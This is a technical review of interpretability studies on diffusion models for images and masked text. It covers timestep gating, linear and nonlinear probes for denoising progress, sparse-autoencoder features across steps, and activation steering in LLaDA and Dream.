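The sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the content score is 0, a time bias of 2 gives a gate of 0.88, and a bias of −2 gives 0.12. The bias can set a sensible default gate for each stage, while the content score still adjusts the gate at each position.

They trained three models on 100 million images with structured captions and tested them on DPG-Bench, which measures how well pictures match their prompts. With short prompts unlike the training captions, the ordinary model scored 55.5, the one with content-only gates 59.0, and TSGate 60.7. At the noisiest step, image positions in TSGate directed 15.9 percentage points more of their attention to the text than in the model with content-only gates. Late in denoising, TSGate's image positions directed less attention to the text than those in the ordinary model. This pattern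 fits the argument, since the text is more reliable than the picture while the picture is mostly noise.

Zhang and colleagues also reversed the order of the learned biases across timesteps, while the rest of the network still received the correct timestep. The score fell by 2.6 points, so the benefit depends on applying the biases at the right stages. Because the reversal changes both early and late steps, the drop doesn't show that the early ones matter most.

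The time bias may be useful mainly in the first layer. A version with the bias only there scored 60.4 and kept 93.8% of TSGate's gain over the ordinary model. However, much of that gain comes from the content gates, which both versions have in every layer. The first-layer bias kept about 82% of the improvement over a model whose gates depend only on content, but only about 12% on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions. The first-layer bias was therefore enough for some tasks but not others, even though adaLN still supplied the timestep to every layer.

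The argument concerns hidden content, since the noise level is easy to estimate from a very noisy picture. All three models also received the timestep through adaLN, so the extra bias added no information about time. TSGate's advantage must therefore come from where and how the signal enters the network. If so, a noise level estimated from the image should work almost as well in the same place.

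## Probes that read the timestep from hidden activations

Probes for the timestep are most informative in networks that must infer it from their input. Three studies from 2026 trained probes on such networks. In May, Lu probed a 400-layer image transformer in *Mean Mode Screaming*. In July, Catruna and Radoi probed six small masked text models, and Rulli and colleagues probed LLaDA and Dream.

| | 400-layer image model | Six small text models | LLaDA and Dream |
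|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity predicted | Diffusion time t | Mask fraction | Denoising progress τ |
| What the probe receives | Summary of many tokens | Vector of one token | Vector of one token |
| Type of probe | Linear | Linear | Five-block network, also linear |
| R² | Near 1 at every depth | 0.82 to 0.91 after the first attention layer | Above 0.5 in every LLaDA layer |
| Untrained network as a control | Yes | None reported | None reported |
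| Shuffled labels as a control | Yes | None reported | None reported |

The R² values can't be compared directly because the three probes predict different quantities, and a summary of hundreds of tokens contains much less random variation than the vector of one token.

### An image transformer without a timestep input

Lu built the image network to study why very deep transformers sometimes collapse during training. Lu left out adaLN and the time embedding to keep the residual stream as the main path between layers. A separate encoder compresses each ImageNet picture into 256 tokens. The noise follows flow matching's straight-line schedule. The caption's tokens join the same sequence, so attention can move information between picture and text.

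Lu added noise to validation pictures at times t drawn evenly between 0 and 1, ran the trained network on them, and recorded three summaries at each layer: the average of the image tokens, the average of the text tokens, and how far the image tokens typically deviated from their average. Lu then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict t from each summary. Lu kept all noisy versions of a picture in the same set, either training or test, so that memorising training pictures could not improve a probe's test score.

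Probes predicted t almost perfectly from the average image token at every depth. They could also predict it from the average text token after a few layers. A caption is the same at every noise level, so the text tokens enter the network with no information about t. Attention must have carried that information to them from the image tokens.

The result for the image tokens is harder to interpret, because Lu's averaging may combine information that the network itself doesn't combine. If a token holds 64 noisy values, an ideal estimate of the noise level from that token alone has a relative error of about 9%. Averaging 256 such estimates reduces the error to about 0.6%. A probe on the average could therefore be very accurate even if each token held only a rough, local estimate. The text tokens don't have this problem, since they have no noise of their own to measure.

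Lu also found that deviations from the token average predict t, so the network does not hold t only in the average. In a separate experiment, Lu removed the token average inside the network, and training got worse. The network may have needed the average for its timestep signal, but the average also carries other information about the whole picture.

### The controls in the image study

Lu's first control was to predict t from simple statistics of the noisy input. Lu then added a hidden-state summary to the regression and measured how much of the remaining squared error disappeared:

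fraction removed = 1 − (squared error with input statistics and hidden state) / (squared error with input statistics alone)

If the statistics alone left an error of 8 units and adding the hidden states reduced it to 0.4, the fraction of error removed would be 0.95. Lu reports that the hidden states removed nearly all of the error the statistics left.

The difficulty of this test depends on which statistics Lu used, and Lu describes them only as scalar. The average squared value, which Chávez uses, would be a weak choice for this network. If the compressed pictures have an average square of 1, their noisy versions have an average square of (1 − t)² + t². This value is the same at t and 1 − t (0.68 at both 0.2 and 0.8, for example), so a straight-line fit to it would explain none of the variance in t. A better estimate of t from the input might have left little error to remove. The small convolutional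 estimator of Sun and colleagues, for instance, estimated t accurately from noisy pixels alone.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) found that the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about models that generate human movement. Ghorbani trained probes to predict physical properties of the finished motion, such as the body's balance, from activations partway through denoising. Against the usual baselines, the activations seemed to hold more information about the finished motion than the model's own estimate of it. But once Ghorbani tuned the readouts from the activations and the estimate equally well, adding a layer's activations to the estimate improved the scores for balance and flight by at most 0.01. The clear exception was the rate at which jumping bodies fall, for which the activations added about 0.08 to R² early in denoising.

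Ghorbani explains that processing cannot create information about the outcome but can make it easier to extract. The same holds for the timestep in a blind network. When a probe on the activations beats a readout of the input, it is because the timestep is easier for that type of readout to extract from the activations.

The shuffled-label control fits the probe to times that belong to other examples. Each summary vector in Lu's network has 1,024 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can fit about a thousand random labels exactly. A probe fitted to shuffled times should still fail on new pictures. If it didn't, information would be leaking from the training set into the test set.

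The most revealing control was an untrained network with random weights, whose image tokens already allowed substantial prediction of t in the early layers. This can happen because averaging 256 tokens cuts the noise to a sixteenth of its strength in one token, while the picture's average shrinks only by the factor 1 − t. If the compressed pictures have a typical average that differs from zero, the average token moves towards zero as t rises, and random weights preserve that movement. Lu concludes that the signal exists before training, and that training keeps it intact through hundreds of layers and carries it to the text tokens.

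### Small text models and the first attention layer

Catruna and Radoi probed models simple enough to analyse part by part. The models have two or three attention layers, with 16 heads each, and no feed-forward layers or timestep input. They process 512 tokens at a time, each represented by a vector of 512 numbers. Before the analysis, Catruna and Radoi replaced every normalisation layer with a fixed linear map and briefly retrained the models, which barely changed their accuracy at predicting text.

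A linear probe then predicted the fraction of masked tokens from the vector at one position. The probe's R² was about 0 at the input embeddings, but after the first attention layer it ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 across the six models, at both masked and visible positions. If all mask fractions are equally likely, those values correspond to a typical error of 0.12 to 0.09 in the predicted fraction.

The probe's score of zero at the embeddings is a useful control because it shows that the probe could not predict the mask fraction from the token's identity or position. Only attention moves information between positions in these models, so the information about the mask fraction must have come from the first attention layer.

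### How one attention head can compute the mask fraction

An attention head computes a vector of values for every position, then gives each position a weighted average of them. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose one component of the value vector is 1 for a mask and 0 for any word, and the head weights all 512 positions equally. If 128 of them hold masks, that component of the output is

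128 × (1/512) × 1 + 384 × (1/512) × 0 = 0.25

The head's output, 0.25, is the mask fraction. Every position receives the same value, whether it holds a mask or a word, because the attention weights are the same everywhere. The head adds this value to the residual stream, where a linear probe can read it.

The example still works if the head is somewhat less tidy, as a real one would be. If the words' values average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the output is still close to 0.25. If each mask instead gets twice the weight of a word, the output becomes 256/640, or 0.40. The output then no longer equals the mask fraction, but it still rises steadily as the fraction rises, so a probe can learn to convert between them.

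Later attention layers can preserve the result too. Lu proves that attention doesn't change any component that is identical at every position. If all 512 positions hold 0.25, any weighted average of them is also 0.25.

Equal attention to the whole text is not the only way to reach the scores that Catruna and Radoi measured. Suppose masks fall at random and all mask fractions are equally likely. The share of masks among just n positions then predicts the fraction for the whole text with

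R² = n / (n + 2)

Nine positions are enough for an R² of 0.82, and twenty for 0.91. While studying how the models copy repeated text, Catruna and Radoi found heads in the first layer that attend mainly to the two tokens on each side. Those four neighbours alone would give an R² of 0.67. So a high R² on randomly masked text doesn't show that the model has counted masks across the whole text.

Catruna and Radoi kept the words around a masked position fixed and added masks only at distant positions. The entropy of the prediction, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats, equivalent to choosing among 34% to 57% more equally likely words. Distant masks also hide words that might have helped, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the model tracks the mask fraction. But the predictions also shifted when they copied the component along the probed direction from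 a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one, which suggests that this direction responds to more than the nearest neighbours.

### Probing LLaDA and Dream

Rulli and colleagues worked with Dream and LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA further trained on preferences. Their main probe has five blocks, each containing a linear layer, a normalisation and a smooth non-linear function. A final sigmoid keeps the probe's estimate between 0 and 1. For LLaDA's vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe has about 10.5 million parameters, compared with about 4,100 for a linear probe.

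The researchers trained the probes on 300 examples and validated them on another 100, recording activations throughout each response's generation. They also varied the response length and the number of steps, which prevents a probe from relying only on the number of visible tokens. With 64 visible tokens, τ is 0.5 in a 128-token response but 0.25 in a 256-token response, so such a probe would make large errors.

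In LLaDA, the R² stayed above 0.5 at every layer, and masked tokens gave slightly better predictions than visible ones. In Dream, the scores were also high through most of the network and fell somewhat in the deeper layers. Masked tokens probably gave better predictions because they all enter the network with the same embedding. The vector of a visible token also contains information about a particular word, which the probe has to ignore.

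When a probe receives masked and visible tokens together, an R² of 0 is too low a baseline, because a random token is more likely to be a mask early in generation and a word late in it. If τ is spread evenly, a probe that predicts 1/3 for every mask and 2/3 for every word already has an R² of 1/3, without any information from other positions. The scores for masked tokens alone are better evidence, since every token in that test is a mask and the probe can't use token identity to predict τ.

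The averaging head described above would not give τ directly in these models. Rulli and colleagues measure τ over the response only, but attention also covers the prompt, which has no masks. If half of a 256-token response is masked, τ is 0.5 regardless of prompt length, but masks make up 36% of the whole sequence with a 100-token prompt and 20% with a 400-token prompt. To recover τ, the model would have to restrict the average to the response or correct for the length of the prompt. Rulli and colleagues do not identify the circuit that produces the signal, and they leave open whether it depends on an explicit mask ratio or some other statistic of the sequence.

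### Where linear probes fail

Linear probes predicted τ well in the early and middle layers of both models. In deeper layers their scores fell faster than those of the five-block probes, and in the last layers they did no better than guessing the average τ. In LLaDA, linear probes trained only on visible tokens did noticeably worse than those trained on masks or on all tokens, but in Dream the choice of tokens made little difference.

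Rulli and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers still contain the information, but in a form that a linear readout can't capture. The five-block probes also lost accuracy in the last layers. The final vectors must specify a prediction for each position, which may leave less room for information about the whole response.

When the probes were applied to the mean activation vector for each stage of denoising, their readings correlated with true progress at 0.976 in LLaDA and 0.962 in Dream. These numbers are not comparable with the R² values for single tokens, because correlation ignores errors of scale. Readings that ran only from 0.4 to 0.6 could still have a correlation of 1 with a τ that ran from 0 to 1.

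Averaging over many tokens also removes most of the word-specific variation that makes the timestep hard to read from a single token. For example, if each token's activation along some direction equals τ plus a word-specific part with a standard deviation of 1, τ explains only about 8% of the variance across single tokens. Averaging over 400 tokens reduces that standard deviation to 0.05, and τ then explains 97%. As Rulli and colleagues point out, mean vectors can therefore be very orderly even when linear probes fail on individual tokens. However, later layers work with individual tokens, so orderly averages don't guarantee that the model can use the signal at any one position.

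### What a flexible probe can and cannot do

Individual vectors in LLaDA and Dream almost certainly carry information about the progress of the whole response. With 10 million parameters, the probe may do some of the computation itself, but it could not have counted the masks from one token's vector. Memorisation is also a poor explanation for its scores on examples outside its training set.

It is less clear that the models represent progress as a separate quantity, because a flexible probe can combine weak clues that the network never combines. The probe might estimate τ from side effects of denoising, such as how specific the context seems, how sharply the vector favours one word and whether the token is near a finished sentence.

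Ghorbani reviews several ways to limit this problem, including control tasks, which measure how much a probe can learn by memorising, and comparisons of accuracy across probes of different complexity. It would also be useful to train the same five-block probe on a quantity that is of little use for LLaDA's task, such as the share of visible tokens that are commas. If the R² were as high as for τ, the probe's success on τ would not be evidence that LLaDA represents progress in particular. The linear probes partly address the problem, since they have little capacity of their own and worked well in the early and middle layers. They do not support the five-block results in the late layers, where Rulli and colleagues found their clearest steering effects.

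### Why the text studies need an untrained baseline

Neither text study reports testing a probe on an untrained network, where it would probably score well. Such a network still gives every mask the same embedding, and its attention scores are usually small, so its heads weight all positions almost equally.

Suppose an untrained head turns each token into a vector of length 1, with random directions for different words, and averages the vectors. If 128 of 512 tokens are masks, their vectors all point the same way and contribute a vector of length 0.25 to the average. The other 384 tokens, if they are all different words, point in unrelated directions and contribute a vector of length about 0.04. The masks dominate the output, so a linear probe could easily read the mask fraction even though the network has learned nothing.

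The jump in R² from 0 to between 0.82 and 0.91 in the small text models may therefore reflect the architecture more than anything the models learned. Untrained versions might even score higher, since trained heads concentrate on particular tokens and lose the uniform average. In LLaDA and Dream, the signal has to persist through many more layers, so the effect of random weights is harder to predict. Lu's untrained network showed the signal mainly in early layers, which suggests that training makes a difference in the deeper ones.

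Rulli and colleagues propose training small masked models from scratch to see which properties of the signal appear early in training. If measurements began before the first update, such a run would also supply the missing baseline. If the probe's R² were already high at that point, a high R² after training would not be evidence of learning. The trained model could still use the signal, because a network can learn to use a quantity that its architecture already provides.

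### Confidence and other correlates of progress

As a response fills in, the model usually becomes more confident about the remaining words, so a probe could use confidence to estimate the timestep without any count of masks. For example, if a model's average confidence rises from 0.3 when everything is masked to 0.9 at the end, and individual tokens vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.25, a probe that reads only a token's confidence would reach an R² of about 0.32.

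The model's confidence, meaning its highest word probability, might explain part of the gap between the linear and five-block probes in the late layers. The model computes word probabilities by applying a linear map and then a softmax to the final vector, so the highest probability is a non-linear function of that vector. A five-block probe could approximate this function, but a linear probe would have difficulty. Rulli and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the late layers hold progress information in a less linear form, but they don't test whether the probes still predict τ among tokens with equal confidence.

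The timestep signal also correlates with particular words. When Rulli and colleagues steered Dream towards the end of denoising, it often produced end-of-sequence tokens too early. They infer that the signal is mixed up with which words become more or less likely as denoising advances, rather than being a neutral counter.

A better test would vary confidence while holding progress fixed. A researcher could mask half of a multiplication table and half of a list of random names, so that τ is 0.5 in both but the missing tokens are easy to predict in the table and hard to predict in the list. If the probe gave the same reading for both, confidence could not be driving it. Catruna and Radoi's distant-mask experiment doesn't separate the two, because the mask fraction and the entropy rose together.

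The source of the activations also matters. Rulli and colleagues recorded them while the models were generating text, so the visible words were the models' own output. Lu recorded them from real pictures with a known amount of added noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that during generation, the noise in a picture can differ from the scheduled level. A blind network has no access to the schedule, so a probe that measures its internal noise estimate should track the actual noise in the picture. Running Lu's probe during generation would show whether it tracks that noise.

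### Probes in other diffusion models

Most other probing studies of diffusion models look for something other than the timestep, and their designs usually can't show whether the activations encode it. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained linear probes on three video models to predict whether a scene was physically plausible. *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network* (2026) trained linear probes to recover the noise pattern ε from the layers of an image model at six fixed times. Both studies fitted a separate probe for each time or denoising step, so the timestep never varied within a probe's data and the probe could not learn to predict it. Even recovering ε perfectly would not reveal the timestep, because ε has a standard deviation of 1 at every noise level.

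For audio, there seems to be no published timestep probe, and *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) describes the interpretability of diffusion models as largely underexplored. In chemistry, *Molecular relaxation by reverse diffusion with time step prediction* (2024) trained a separate network to estimate the diffusion step from a distorted molecule. That network reads the input, so its success is not evidence of what the denoiser's activations contain. The task gets harder at high noise, where distorted versions of different molecules overlap. Molecule size probably limits accuracy too, since a molecule of 20 atoms has only 60 coordinates, which fix the noise level to within about 9% at best.

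Masked text needs no such estimator, and *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) treats the number of visible tokens as its natural noise level. The only uncertainty for a probe on a masked model is how much information about that number reaches the vector it reads.

Researchers often train auxiliary models on a network's activations. Rulli and colleagues argue from their probe results that in masked text models these need no separate timestep input, because the activations already contain the information. Evidence from image models suggests some caution. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders, small models that imitate one feed-forward layer using only a few active features at a time, and gave them the timestep as an input. Without it, the transcoders for the text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

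The image result may not carry over to LLaDA, but it shows that a probe can find information that another model can't easily use. The activations may well have contained the timestep, but a transcoder would still have had to use some of its few features to extract it, and more to represent how the layer's behaviour changes with it.

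## Features that change across denoising steps

Many studies record a diffusion model's activations throughout a run to look for something other than the timestep, such as human figures in a picture or signs that an answer will be correct. They usually find that the activations change from step to step, but this doesn't show that the model represents the timestep. A partly generated text contains different words at step 10 and step 100, so even a network that responds only to the words will have different activations.

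### Two texts at two levels of masking

Suppose a masked text model receives a ferry timetable and a soup recipe, first with masks at 75% of the positions and then at 25%. One feature in the model responds to ferries, and another tracks denoising progress τ. Their activations might be:

| Input | Ferry feature | Progress feature |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable, 75% masks | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Recipe, 75% masks | 0 | 0.25 |
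| Timetable, 25% masks | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Recipe, 25% masks | 0 | 0.75 |

When the two texts are equally masked, the progress feature has the same value for both, but the ferry feature does not. When the same timetable has fewer masks, both features rise, the ferry feature because more visible words give the model more evidence about ferries. A researcher who only averaged over texts would see the ferry feature rise from 0.1 to 0.4 during denoising and could mistake it for a signal of time.

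Features in image models change between denoising steps because the input changes. For example, features for fur become more active as noise clears from a photograph of a dog. Most image networks also receive the timestep, which directly rescales their activations, so their features can change even if the image stays the same.

### Early and late features in images

Much of this work uses sparse autoencoders, because a single number in a network's activations often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to approximate an activation vector as closely as possible by a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a learned list of thousands. These directions, called features, often correspond to one recognisable thing each, such as a breed of dog.

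In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) trained separate sparse autoencoders at several timesteps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose timesteps run from 0 (clean) to 1,000 (pure noise). They checked whether the ten images that most strongly activated a feature belonged to the same class. The features matched breeds in pet photographs best at timestep 25 and categories of everyday objects best at timestep 200.

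Noise hides fine detail before it hides outlines, which could explain the difference. But the two results come from different layers, and the effect of the timestep was small. A classifier trained on the layer used for pets identified the breed 88.6% of the time at timestep 25 and 86.9% at timestep 200. Each autoencoder was also trained on only one timestep, so it could not learn features that track the timestep.

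Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Innate One-Step Generators*, tracked whole layers instead of features, recording the output of each block in an image U-Net over 256 sampling steps. The deep layers, which process a shrunken version of the image, were most active near the noisy start, and most of the shallow layers peaked at the end. Because Zheng and Yang rescaled each layer's output to run from 0 to 1 over the whole process, their results show when a layer peaks but not how much it changes.

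Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, measured how often individual features were active at each timestep. They used an existing autoencoder for one layer of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and recorded the 20 strongest features for each image at each timestep. A feature's activity profile is the share of images at each timestep for which it is among these 20. They selected up to three peaks in each profile, then searched for an artificial image that activated the feature strongly at each peak.

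For feature 9984, the search produced diagonal strokes from top left to bottom right at every peak. The feature was more common at some timesteps than others, but its meaning stayed the same, like the ferry feature's. For feature 10331, the search produced human figures at timesteps 621 and 381 but only plain images at 121. Feature 10331 had its highest activation, 6.7, at timestep 621, the peak where it ranked in the top 20 least often.

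Whether a feature ranks in the top 20 also depends on how strongly other features activate. A feature with a constant activation of 3 would drop out of the top 20 if the number of stronger features rose from ten to thirty. Its profile would then change over the run even though its own activation did not.

### Subtracting what carries over

Once a cat appears in a partly generated picture, cat features tend to stay active until the end of denoising. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) removes the part of each activation predictable from an earlier one, to find out when such content first enters.

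Researchers recorded the activations of one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six timesteps while it generated 50,000 images. At each timestep, they subtracted the average activation over all images and rescaled the result. They then fitted a linear regression to predict each activation from the one at the previous recorded timestep, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted values. If the regression predicts 1.8 and the actual value is 2.5, the difference is 0.7. A single autoencoder receives the first activation and the five differences together, so each of its features describes how the activation changes over the whole run.

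The comparison below is with an autoencoder trained on the same six activations without the regression step. A transition is the interval between two recorded timesteps.

| Measure | Without regression | With regression |
|---|---|---|
| Features with at least 60% of their change at one transition | 4% | 64% |
| The same, measured from simple differences between timesteps | 37% | 59% |
| Prompt switches dated correctly by a classifier (chance: 25%) | 31% | 45% |
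| Variance of the original activations explained | 58% | 47% |

The first row exaggerates the advantage because it measures change relative to the same regression that the new method uses. The advantage is much smaller when change is measured with simple differences. The new features also represent the original activations less accurately.

For the third row, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. They then used a classifier to predict the step from the difference between the features of the altered and unaltered runs. In a second test, they inferred the step without a classifier, from the five features that had changed most. They identified the correct step in 60% of cases with the regression and 25% without it.

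The method can show when content changes, but it would miss a signal that encodes only the timestep. If activation along some direction rose by the same amount in every image, subtracting the average at each timestep would remove that signal, and so would comparing two runs at the same steps. The test can succeed even if the network doesn't represent time, because the timing comes from the autoencoder's input, which has a separate place for each timestep.

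### Readers trained at a single step

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu used a language model to answer questions about a picture from the image model's activations (*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, November 2026). They ran the image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for 28 steps. A small network converts the activations into 64 vectors, which the language model receives along with a question such as "What colour is the hat?" They trained three versions of this system, one each for steps 6, 13 and 21.

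At step 6, the reader correctly answered 66.6% of questions about details the prompt left open. A vision model that saw the image model's estimate of the finished picture at that step got 43.5% right, and a reader without activations got 35.9% right. The activations therefore contained information about the final picture that the vision model could not get from the estimate.

Accuracy on layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, while accuracy on textures, clothing and colours improved a great deal. Accuracy on the number of objects improved mostly between steps 13 and 21. Yamamoto and colleagues caution that a low score at an early step may mean either that the information is absent or that the reader cannot extract it.

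Each reader was most accurate at or near the step it was trained on and less accurate at distant steps. Yamamoto and colleagues link this decline to shifts in the distribution of activations. This is evidence that activations differ between steps in ways that affect a reader's accuracy, but the shifts could come from the changing picture, the falling noise or the supplied timestep. Each reader also receives the timestep as an input and was trained with only one value of it, so an unfamiliar value could explain part of the decline.

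To narrow this down, one could take activations from step 21, subtract the average for that step, add the average for step 6, and run the step-6 reader on the result. If its accuracy recovered, most of the problem would be a shift common to all pictures, as we would expect from a signal of the timestep or noise level. If not, the problem would lie largely in changes that differ from picture to picture.

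### Which words settle first

In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Harry Lu (2026) studied how the predictions of the text model LLaDA settle over 32 steps. Each of the three runs used 200 test passages from Wikipedia, each 10 to 25 tokens long, with 40% of the tokens masked at the start. Lu recorded the step after which the prediction for each masked token no longer changed.

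Predictions for numbers settled first, at step 3.37 on average, followed by nouns (4.07), verbs (4.46), function words such as "the" and "of" (4.92) and punctuation (4.97). This order was stable across the three runs, but the averages span only 1.6 of the 32 steps. The averages also include wrong predictions that never changed. In the run Lu examined most closely, predictions fixed from step 0 were right 62% of the time, compared with 31% for those that settled between steps 5 and 9. A token's settling time therefore probably depends partly on how easy the token is to predict.

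Lu also trained linear probes on the final layer to identify each masked token's part of speech, its broad category (such as "number" or "entity"), and the exact token. Accuracy rose only slightly between the first and last steps, from 57.9% to 60.2% for part of speech, 59.8% to 62.3% for category, and 13.4% to 15.5% for the exact token.

Lu concludes that broad labels are recoverable earlier and more robustly than exact words. The figures support "more robustly" better than "earlier", since the gap was already present at step 0 and barely changed. The token probe also had a much harder task, because it chose among about 3,400 tokens and a third of the correct answers had never appeared in its training data. The experiment left 60% of each passage visible from the start, so it can't show what happens early in ordinary generation, when the whole response is masked.

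At the end of the run, separate probes for each step scored 58.6% for part of speech and 14.6% for the token, no better than a single probe used for all 32 steps. Unlike the image probes, these probes did not seem to require a different readout for each step. But each separate probe had far fewer examples, and the text changes little once most of the gaps have stable predictions.

### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

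In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether LLaDA and Dream would produce a correct answer. They recorded activations at seven points in a 128-step run and fitted separate probes at each point. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

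| Task | AUC at step 0 | AUC late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data in JSON format | 0.78 to 0.80 | about 0.04 higher |
| School mathematics | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Short computer programs | 0.75 to 0.76 | 0.84 to 0.87 |
| Multiple-choice science | 0.61 to 0.67 | 0.71 to 0.75 |

At step 0 the response is all masks, so the probe can only use the prompt. A probe on the prompt activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the model Dream was built from, did about as well on most tasks. Chiu and Liu conclude that the early signal mostly reflects how hard the question is. They also used activations at step 1 to pick the most promising of five runs for each JSON question, but this did not improve results.

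The later AUC gains of 0.08 to 0.11 on mathematics, programs and science come as the models fill in their answers. By the last step, the probe uses activations from a nearly complete response. It measures more than superficial properties of the text, since it beat a classifier based on length, formatting and the chosen answer letter in seven of eight comparisons. But we would expect AUC to rise as the answer gradually becomes available, whether or not the model represents the step.

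The most informative layer sometimes changed during the run. For JSON, layers 17 to 23 of Dream gave the best results up to step 16, and layers 4 to 7 did from step 32 onwards. For the other tasks, the best layer stayed between 15 and 25. Researchers who study only one layer could therefore mistake information that has moved to another layer for information that has disappeared. But the best layer can also change by chance when several layers score almost equally.

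### Equal masking, different words

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on LLaDA and Dream. They then tracked the strongest features at each position while Dream answered 800 school mathematics questions, filling in one token per step for 128 steps. They compared three sets of runs. In one, Dream filled the positions in random order. In the other two, it started with the positions where it was most confident, using a different measure of confidence in each.

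The overlap between two neighbouring steps is the number of features their lists share, divided by the number that appear in either list. If two lists of 20 features have 15 in common, the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6.

When Dream filled positions in random order, the features changed little from step to step. With the confidence-based orders, features at masked positions changed a lot early on and then settled. In deep layers, features also kept changing at positions that already had a word. Dream filled one token per step in all three orders, so the number of masks at a given step was the same and can't alone explain the differences. They must depend on which positions Dream filled and what words it put there.

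Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help predict how well an order works, since accuracy was 8% with random order and 56% and 59% with the other two. Three orders are too few to establish that link. Random order also produced mostly wrong answers, so its features may differ because the text was worse.

The strongest feature at a position usually stayed the same from step to step under all three orders. This doesn't rule out a progress signal, because the measure records only which features are strongest, not their values. A feature whose value rose steadily from 5 to 10 over the run could remain the strongest throughout and appear unchanged.

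### Separating content from the step

A better design would run many texts at many levels of masking, with several random masks for each combination. Researchers could then divide each feature's variance into parts that depend on the text, the masking level, and the combination of the two. For the ferry feature in the example, the text accounts for 58% of the variance, the masking level for 21%, and the combination for 21%. For the progress feature, the masking level accounts for all of it.

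In image networks that receive a timestep, the supplied timestep and the actual noise normally change together. To separate their effects, researchers would have to combine each picture with several noise levels and each noise level with several supplied timesteps. Szokalski and Modrzejewski did a small part of this when they searched for artificial images with and without the noise that matched the supplied timestep. For four of the six autoencoder features they compared, neither version was clearly better. They judged the images by eye, so they could have missed small effects of the noise.

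Even a feature that depends almost entirely on the masking level may track the model's confidence instead of its progress through denoising. Researchers could separate the two in a masked text model by changing the number of masks without hiding any useful words.

Suppose an answer fills the first 100 positions of a 256-position response window, and position 101 holds a visible end-of-text token. The other 155 positions can only contain more end-of-text tokens, so masking them lowers τ from 1 to about 0.39 but leaves nothing uncertain about the answer. At the positions of the answer's words, a feature that tracks progress should fall, while one that reflects the answer's content should stay nearly the same. A feature that responds to visible end-of-text tokens would also fall. A second response, with 256 ordinary words and no masks, can distinguish it from the progress feature, because the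 progress feature should be high there and the end-of-text feature should be low.

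## Steering and patching the progress signal in text models

To test whether the progress signal affects what a model writes, Rulli and colleagues steered LLaDA and Dream, and Catruna and Radoi patched six small models.

### Replacing one stage's average with another's

Rulli and colleagues divided denoising progress τ into 100 bins. For each bin and layer, they averaged the activations over all response positions in many examples. This gave 3,200 mean vectors for LLaDA's 32 layers and 2,800 for Dream's 28. If h is one token's activation, the steered activation is

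h̃ = h − μ(current) + μ(target)

where μ(current) is the layer's mean vector for the present bin and μ(target) is the one for the bin the researchers choose.

Suppose that, along one direction, the mean is 2.0 at τ = 0.25 and 5.0 at τ = 0.75. Steering a token from the first timestep to the second changes its value from 3.1 to 3.1 − 2.0 + 5.0 = 6.1. The token stays 1.1 above the mean, so steering preserves its difference from the average. The researchers steered every token so that no position kept the old signal, then ran the remaining layers as usual.

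As a control, they added a random vector of the same length as μ(target) − μ(current). They drew it from a Gaussian with the covariance of the layer's activations at that step, so it tends to point in directions in which real activations vary.

The researchers compared the predictions with and without steering using confidence, entropy and KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. For example, if steering changes the probabilities of two words from 60% and 40% to 80% and 20%, confidence rises by 0.20, entropy falls by 0.17 nats and the KL divergence is 0.10 nats.

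### Effects in the late layers

The effects were strongest near the end of both networks. At layer 29 of LLaDA, steering towards a later stage raised confidence and lowered entropy, while steering towards an earlier stage did the reverse. The KL divergence grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the current and target stages. Steering at layer 25 of Dream had similar effects, and the pattern in LLaDA was the same for responses of 64 and 128 tokens.

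Random vectors produced no consistent trend in confidence or entropy, and about half the KL divergence that the steering vector did. The lack of a trend is weak evidence, because a random vector and its opposite are equally likely and tend to have opposite effects, which cancel on average. The KL comparison is more informative, but the difference is modest. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of a vector's length, so a random vector about 1.4 times as long would have produced the same divergence as the steering vector.

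The random control in the LLaDA experiment is stricter than it may look. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), a study of ordinary language models, uses "random-difference" directions as a control, obtained by subtracting one activation from another chosen at random. If activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, these directions have the same distribution as the random vectors in the LLaDA experiment. But the study also keeps each activation's length constant when it changes the direction, while Rulli and colleagues matched only the length of the added vector, so their steering could change the activations' length.

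Steering can change a text model's word probabilities without changing how the words rank, because the model normalises its final vector before computing word scores. Suppose the vector has one part of length 3 that affects the scores and a perpendicular part of length 4 that doesn't, for a total length of 5. If steering removes the second part, the first is 5/3 times as large after normalisation as it would have been. Between two words whose scores originally differed by 1, the probability of the higher-scoring one then rises from 73% to 84%.

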